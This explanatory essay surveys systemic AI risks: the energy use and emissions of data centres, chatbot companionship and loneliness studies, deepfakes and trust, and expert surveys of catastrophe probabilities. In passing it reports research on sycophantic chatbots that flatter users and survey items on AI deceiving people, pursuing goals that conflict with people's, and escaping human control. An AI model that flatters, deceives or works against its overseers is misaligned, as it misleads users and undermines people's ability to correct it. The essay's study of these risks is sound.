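AI's present burden on the environment is not a superrisk, because engineers can measure it and governments know how to reduce it. It would become one if it grew faster than they could respond. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* lists the environment as a category of systemic risk and says that such risks tend to build up gradually. It does not judge how plausible any of them are.

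Measurements run to 2025, and the IEA's projections run to 2035. Anything later is extrapolation or thought experiment.

If data centres' electricity use kept growing at 17 per cent a year, its rate in 2025, it would reach about 2,300 TWh in 2035 and 24,600 TWh in 2050. The 2050 figure is 86 per cent of all the electricity the world used in 2025. If gas-fired power stations supplied all the electricity data centres used in 2050, they would emit roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, about a quarter of what the world's energy use emits now. That would badly set back climate policy and could help to cause a global catastrophe. The same growth would do far less damage to the climate if the electricity came from nuclear and solar power.

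Such growth is unlikely to continue for 25 years without interruption. Shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections are already slowing construction, and investors will stop paying if AI does not earn enough. But shortages can also make the growth dirtier, as they did in Memphis. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

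Planners also have to decide on power stations and transmission lines years before they know how much electricity AI will need. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports that one research firm raised its forecast of American data centres' electricity use in 2035 by 83 per cent between December 2025 and July 2026. Governments that plan for too little electricity may burn whatever fuel is quickest to obtain.

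### A thought experiment about automated industry

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines something more extreme. In this scenario, developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, superintelligent systems run companies, and governments barely interfere with markets. A company's growth depends heavily on the earnings it keeps:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − wear on equipment − taxes

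Companies that retain more of their profits can invest more, so they grow and displace the others. Over time, the economy fills with firms that maximise growth, even if nobody chose that goal. The environment affects this growth only by changing output. A polluted river that makes people ill costs a firm nothing unless it also halts the firm's factory, the firm needs those people, or the law makes it pay.

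The machines in this scenario would be extraordinarily efficient, but Pueyo expects an "extreme rebound effect", in which firms use every saving to expand until they disrupt ecosystems everywhere. Food could also become unaffordable, as in the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Even clean energy use could not grow indefinitely, because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Today this adds about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with roughly 3 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have emitted. If energy use grew a hundredfold, waste heat would add about 4 watts. That would take 156 years at 3 per cent growth a year, or 18 years at 30 per cent, the kind of rate that some writers on superintelligence imagine. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, since sunlight warms the ground anyway, but fusion reactors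 and solar power beamed from space would not avoid the problem.

The arithmetic is sound, but Pueyo leaves out most of what would prevent the scenario by deliberately ignoring political restraint and supposing almost unlimited technology. Governments have often curbed profitable pollution. Britain has halved its greenhouse gas emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown by more than two-thirds, though it also imports more of its manufactured goods. Laws like Britain's depend on governments that answer to people who need clean air and food. Automated industry would become an existential danger only if it could expand as quickly as in Pueyo's scenario and governments could no longer tax or restrain the companies that ran it.

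## What could advanced AI do to relations between people?

AI could affect relationships between people in three ways. Some people may confide in chatbots instead of friends, partners or advisers. AI-made fakes may lead people to distrust what they see and hear. And AI may do so much work, teaching and care that people need one another less, even if they never confide in a chatbot or fall for a fake. These effects are harder to measure than a data centre's electricity use, because researchers mostly have to ask people how they feel.

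### Chatbots as friends and advisers

AI companions are chatbots that play a lasting character, such as a friend or romantic partner. Many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for company. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one used AI companions, nearly four in five companion users would still have a close friend.

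People who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else explains both.

The evidence that chatbots increase loneliness depends on how researchers measure loneliness. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who used chatbots more for company later felt lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

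Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion platform Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using chatbots heavily for social purposes had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first and turned to chatbots afterwards.

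Randomised experiments are better at separating cause from effect, and most have found small effects or none. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion gave about as much short-term relief from loneliness as talking to another person. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

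Making a chatbot friendlier can increase people's attachment to it without benefiting them more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it friendlier or colder, then had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions did no more for people's emotional or social health than the colder ones, but people became more attached to them, even while finding them less engaging over time. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less.

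AI flattery may also make human company seem worse by comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans that compared an AI that affirmed people's views with a neutral one. People who talked to the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with others. In a separate test, 54.6 per cent of 500 people chose the flattering AI over a neutral and a challenging one, so companies have a commercial reason to supply it.

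Heavy users may fare worse than the average person in these trials. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longest ended up lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so this too is a correlation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

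### A death and a lawsuit

Averages can hide rare but severe harm. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the company had released it without adequate protection for children.

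In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no court has ruled on whether the chatbot caused his death.

### Trust in what people see and hear

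A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that imitates a real person. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers and found that people correctly judged whether something was a deepfake about 56 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

Fakes can cause harm even when few people believe them. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 British people versions of a fake video in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Only about 16 per cent were deceived, but about a third were unsure whether it was real, and this group trusted news on social media less. The experiment shows that the video caused uncertainty, but the link between uncertainty and distrust is only a correlation.

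Fakes also help liars, who can dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true report of a scandal as misinformation won back some support if the report was in writing, but not if it was a video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available, so such denials may now work against video too.

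Distrust can spread to private conversation as well. In a 2023 study, Jess Hohenstein and colleagues had pairs of people exchange messages while an algorithm suggested replies. People rated partners who used more of the suggestions as more cooperative, but gave lower ratings to partners they *suspected* of using them.

Some extra doubt is healthy. It might have prevented the video-call fraud at Arup, and it may help voters judge AI-made election advertising. But doubt does harm when people stop believing things that are true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people believe them less, even when the headlines were true or written by a person.

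None of these experiments shows that AI has lowered trust across a whole society. AI did not start the decline in Americans' confidence in the mass media, though it may prolong it. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with such confidence fell from 72 per cent in 1976 to 32 per cent in 2016, before modern deepfakes existed.

### Needing one another less

Asking a colleague for advice or a parent for a recipe is also a way of keeping in touch. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested whether ordinary AI use replaces such contact. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Of these users, 84 per cent used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

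The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the other group, by 0.10 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people in person, without working noticeably more or less. When they described how their social lives had changed, about 8 per cent mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial ended, but the researchers found no effect on mood or general well-being.

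This is the best evidence that AI can reduce human contact even when nobody uses it as a friend, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel better. About 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group, and the people who left may have differed from those who stayed. Some participants also credited spending less time on their devices, which people could do without giving up AI.

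At work, AI can do part of what a colleague does. In a 2025 experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that individuals with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. Teams with AI were still the most likely to produce the best ideas, which gives firms that want such ideas a reason to keep people working together.

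People may also share less of what they know. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. But Gordon Burtch and colleagues found no such decline in programming communities on Reddit, where members have stronger social ties. People may be more willing to give up a forum if they use it only to get answers.

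There is less evidence about care. Karen Eggleston and colleagues found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers, mostly on flexible contracts. Those robots did tasks such as lifting and monitoring residents. A machine that could do nearly everything a carer does might have the opposite effect.

### If every user is satisfied

The philosopher Dan Williams takes this possibility furthest in his essay *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*. He expects AI's greatest effects to come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well" rather than from machines that threaten human survival. He presents the essay as a speculative story for a general audience.

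Advanced AI could weaken one of the reasons people treat one another well. They do so partly out of affection, but also because they need friends, customers, colleagues and neighbours, who soon avoid anyone selfish or unreliable. A superintelligent assistant could give better advice than any friend and never tire of listening, so people who had one would lose less by neglecting each other. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about governments in "Gradual Disempowerment".

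Each person's choice can be sensible even if the combined result is bad. Suppose that everyone in a neighbourhood can ask either AI or the neighbours for help. Choosing AI saves a person effort worth 2 points, but deprives the neighbours of company worth 3 points in total. If everyone chooses AI, each person gains 2 points and loses 3, ending up 1 point worse off. But if only one person went back to asking neighbours, that person would lose the 2 points as well, and everyone could still honestly say they were satisfied with the AI.

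The numbers are invented, and the result reverses if the company is worth less than the effort saved. Depending on other people can also be miserable. A disabled man may prefer a machine's help to a resentful relative's, and a woman who relies on her husband's income may be unable to leave him. If AI freed people from this dependence, more of their remaining relationships would be ones they had chosen. People also value some things because a person does them. Millions of people still play chess against one another, although computers have beaten the best players for decades.

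### Television, the internet and phones

People had similar fears about earlier technologies, and some of those fears faded. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues reported on 169 people in Pittsburgh during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more became lonelier and talked less with their families. When the team returned to many of the same people, most of the ill effects had disappeared, and a new group of users generally did well. Kraut also worked on the 2026 ChatGPT trial, which lasted only two weeks, and the change in his earlier results is a good reason not to extrapolate far from it.

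Fears about phones also go further than some of the evidence supports. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026) reports that young people's well-being was more strongly linked to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. This evidence too is correlational, and the study still raised concerns about short-video scrolling.

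Some earlier fears had some basis. When television reached a remote Canadian town in 1973, residents began taking part in fewer community activities. The political scientist Robert Putnam later attributed perhaps a quarter of the decline in American civic life to television and other electronic entertainment. Society survived, but people may reasonably regret the loss of clubs and neighbourhood ties.

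The comparison is also weaker for AI that can take another person's place. A telephone conversation requires another person, and a television cannot respond to its viewer, but a chatbot can hold a conversation, give advice and flatter its user with no other person involved. Zhao and colleagues observe that earlier technologies also let people do things without other people's help, but that general-purpose AI could extend this to a much wider range of activities.

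### When does gradual change become a catastrophe?

The futurist Roger Spitz, writing for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future research centre, counts the loss of human agency and choice as an existential risk, in the broad sense that includes harms short of extinction. This idea is easier to apply to a government that takes away people's choices than to people who gradually choose to spend less time together.

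A slow change has no single date when someone could declare an emergency, and it may also alter the standards by which people judge it. Someone born in 2060 might find it odd that her grandparents relied on moody, forgetful friends for advice, while they might think she had never known real friendship. It would be hard to tell who was right, because she would have nothing to compare her experience with and their sense of loss might be nostalgia. Many people made similar complaints when villagers moved to cities, and few would now call that move a catastrophe.

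Whether people can reverse a loss of social ties is a more useful test of its severity than whether they are satisfied. Participants in the ChatGPT trial found more company within two weeks, because their friends, relatives and colleagues were still there. But one person cannot revive a closed club, or a custom of mutual help that the neighbours have forgotten. If most people wanted their old ties back and could not rebuild them, the loss would be much easier to call a catastrophe, even though every step towards it had been voluntary.

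## How likely are catastrophic outcomes, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds of one, so they ask people to estimate them. The estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because surveys ask different people about different events. Depending on the survey, a "catastrophe" can mean anything from $100 billion of damage to human extinction.

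### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The widest-ranging recent estimates come from the MIT survey that Axios summarised as a one-in-five chance of disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The researchers asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

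Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. An expert might put 30 points on minor harm, 40 on substantial, 20 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. The researchers then averaged the answers. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

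The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
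|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 17% | 9% |
| A race between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with mitigation: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). All 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more. Some experts attributed this to economic forces that no safety feature would change. For instance, the companies that build AI are well placed to collect the profits and use them to build more.

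The panel did not agree on what to worry about most. When all the experts could pick up to three risks from the full list, only 27 per cent picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts rated AI users as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, along with people affected by AI whether or not they use it, such as job applicants rejected by a program. They rated firms that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. Among industries, they considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

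The pattern was reversed for responsibility. For most risks, the experts gave the highest scores to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and low scores to the affected public. Saeri and colleagues point out that this is normal in aviation, where passengers face the danger and manufacturers and regulators must prevent it. But aviation has enforceable standards and liability, and AI has few equivalents. A developer that delays a product to make it safer bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so the companies with the most responsibility have weak incentives to act on it.

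The responsibility scores are harder to interpret than the vulnerability scores because each one combined who causes a harm, who has the skills to prevent it and who ought to take the lead. A regulator, for example, may have the duty to lead but lack the skills. The panel also had few members from the bodies it held responsible. Of those who gave their type of employer, 69 per cent worked at universities or other research organisations, 5 per cent in government and 4 per cent at leading AI companies.

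### Testing the Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore it. Participants rated only risks within their own specialities, which may strengthen this effect, because people who study a danger for a living probably take it seriously. Some risks also had small panels, with only 34 experts claiming to know about environmental harm, compared with 163 for AI's lack of transparency.

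A million deaths would be an extraordinary disaster, but $100 billion is a low threshold for "catastrophic". Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage in 2005, and the world economy produces roughly a thousand times as much every year. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

Even the higher bar might not require a dramatic event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025. Five years of losses at that rate would total nearly $105 billion, although AI is involved in only some of these crimes.

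The low bar may also help explain why environmental harm ranks so high. Generating electricity for data centres now emits about 175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from each tonne at $190, which would make the total $33 billion a year, or $166 billion over five years. Much of that electricity is not used for AI, and most of the damage would come after 2030. Still, an expert who judged the harm by its dollar value could reasonably call it catastrophic, while one who judged it by another of the study's criteria, the devastation of continents, would not.

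Averages can also mislead. If nine experts put a risk at 2 per cent and one puts it at 90 per cent, the mean is 10.8 per cent, although nearly all of them think the danger is small. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts in their study disagreed most sharply about how likely catastrophe is.

The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be combined. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined chance.

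The panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of turning catastrophic and the other six at least a 5 per cent chance. The expected number that turn catastrophic is therefore at least (18 × 0.10) + (6 × 0.05), or 2.1, whether or not the risks are independent. If business continues as usual and none of the 24 has caused a catastrophe by September 2030, that will be some evidence that the panel was too pessimistic.

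Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10 per cent chance happen. The researchers chose panellists for their knowledge of AI risks, not for a record of accurate prediction, and nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

### Stricter definitions, lower numbers

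Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on ordinary surveys by including people who have predicted well before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on shorter-range questions. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another.

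The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than 10 per cent of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. The AI experts put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01 per cent. A pandemic that killed two million people would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the tournament, so the two sets of estimates can both be reasonable.

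Definitions do not explain the whole difference. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of about 16 per cent by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure for the risk from dangerous capabilities alone, despite a much higher threshold for deaths and an earlier deadline. Part of the gap may come from the Delphi study's broader criteria and its use of means rather than medians, but its panel was probably also more pessimistic.

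The institute's panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and 10 per cent if it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The 10 per cent figure therefore applies only to the scenario of rapid progress and is not an overall estimate of the risk.

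### Surveys of AI researchers

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of people who build or study AI. According to its *FAQ*, it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 of them (about 15 per cent) took part. One group of respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90 per cent of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

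Another randomly chosen group estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. The 5 and 10 per cent estimates cannot both be right, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to picture, and people's preference for round numbers may have added to the difference.

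The 5 per cent figure is probably not the result of worried people being more likely to respond. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else. The survey's age is a bigger problem, because AI has changed greatly since 2023. AI Impacts ran it again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

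In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name their single biggest worry about AI, not to estimate probabilities. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use, 10 per cent misuse, 9 per cent misinformation and 7 per cent jobs. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control.

O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 responses, more than AI Impacts received, but these came from only about 4 per cent of the 99,516 authors they emailed. Their stated response rate of 7.6 per cent is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey. The answers date from the summer of 2024.

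The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already spreading. Existential risk was the main concern of only 3 per cent of respondents, but the other 97 per cent did not necessarily consider it negligible.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result concerns policy rather than the probability of catastrophe.

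| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk experts, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, as Saeri and colleagues define it | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.35% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.01% (median) |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.08% (median) |
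| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 1% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |

### How wording and selection move the answers

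Wording can matter even more when people estimate dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, reports that researchers in the 2023 survey expected machines to be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2047. When the question was about the "full automation of labor", the median date was 69 years later. The second condition is somewhat stricter, but few people would think the difference justifies a 69-year gap.

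Estimates depend just as much on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50 per cent, ten times that of the 2023 researchers. However, they had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they were asked about AI development that continued "unimpeded".

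Tournaments have this problem too. According to the 2022 tournament's report, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

Excluding everyone with an interest in AI safety would create the opposite bias. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, a basic part of the argument that AI could take over. A skilled engineer who has never heard the argument is poorly placed to reject it. But people who find it unconvincing have little reason to keep studying it, so familiarity may result from worry as well as cause it.

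Individual estimates are even harder to compare, because they come with different time frames and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

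Estimates can also agree without being accurate. Kauk put the 2023 extinction question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Eighteen per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models had probably learned the answer from what people had already written, so their replies are far from independent.

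### What such a probability means

An estimated 5 per cent chance of extinction describes a degree of belief rather than a frequency like an airline's crash rate, because extinction could happen only once. Someone who gives this estimate considers extinction about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty.

People can check probability estimates when there are many similar cases. If it rains on about a tenth of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, her forecasts deserve trust. Nobody can build up such a record for extinction. Under deep uncertainty, forecasters may also leave out events that no one has imagined.

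Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, another gives 0.5 per cent, and you find them equally credible. If no catastrophe happens by then, your confidence in the second forecaster should rise only from 50 to 55 per cent, because both thought that outcome was likely (0.995 / (0.995 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55).

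O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for such numbers treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, former president of a leading AI society, declined to take part in the 2023 survey and thinks its questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat.

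AI Impacts replies that governments cannot avoid guessing, because deciding whether to hurry or restrain a technology requires some assumption about its dangers. It also argues that even rough guesses disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Both replies are sound reasons for asking the question, but they don't justify treating a median of 5 per cent as a measurement. Reporting the full range of answers would partly answer the objection, because a range of 0 to 70 per cent makes the uncertainty obvious.

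### Does disagreement shrink when people argue?

Experts and superforecasters argued for four months in the 2022 tournament without changing each other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially about distant events, where a wrong forecast would never embarrass them. The people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long term, and they overestimated how worried others were. This explanation fits the pattern, but people can also disagree honestly when the evidence does little to settle a question.

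The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the groups were much closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group gave this a 40 per cent chance and the sceptics 30 per cent. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon and how severe the harm could be.

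Events may change minds more than debate does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 panellists twice rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The scale measures importance, though, and a technology can be very important without being catastrophic.

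The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from 2022 that had been settled by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On questions about it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

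AI has also progressed faster than more recent forecasts suggested. In 2025 a quarter of experts gave AI no more than a 30 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and AI solved one in 2026. One such surprise doesn't refute a 30 per cent forecast, but repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that forecasters underestimate how fast AI improves. This gives some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe, which depend partly on how capable AI becomes. It does not show that very capable AI will act against people or that people will fail to stop it.

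### Using the estimates in policy

The estimates are strong enough that governments should not dismiss the danger. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 260, which is high for an outcome that would kill everyone. The estimates also give governments a reason to pay for better evidence, such as independent tests of AI systems and reports of serious incidents.

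The estimates cannot settle a decision that depends on the exact probability. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. It pays for itself only if the original chance is at least 1 per cent, so a government that believed the chance was 0.4 per cent would reject it and one that believed it was 5 per cent would approve it. A $50 million programme with the same effect would pay for itself at any chance above 0.05 per cent, so both governments could approve it despite their different estimates.

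The Delphi study's rankings deserve similar caution. Its 95 per cent intervals for dangerous capabilities (17 to 26 per cent) and a race between developers (12 to 22 per cent) overlap, so another panel could easily have ranked these two risks in the opposite order. The intervals cover only variation among experts, not the chance that experts as a group are wrong.

Governments also cannot use the study to choose which policies to adopt, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. They left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another voluntary guidelines. The fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities shows that the panel thought the danger could be reduced, but no one can attribute the difference to a particular law.

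## Does attention to superintelligence draw effort away from present harms?

The distraction argument is the claim that concern about AI catastrophe takes attention and resources away from present harms. It spread in 2023, soon after scientists and company heads signed their statement on extinction. That June, *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued that talk of doomsday pushes countries to race one another for AI, which brings technology companies more investment and less regulation. It also objected that such talk lets a few executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

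That same month, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the fear of extinction a diversion created by people who had invested heavily in AI. Two months later, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that the real dangers, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, came from products already on the market.

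Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder version of the case in November 2026. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse. But he fears that if panic about AI focuses on extinction, nobody will be able to discuss anything else. He wants governments to work out now how to encourage employers to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them.

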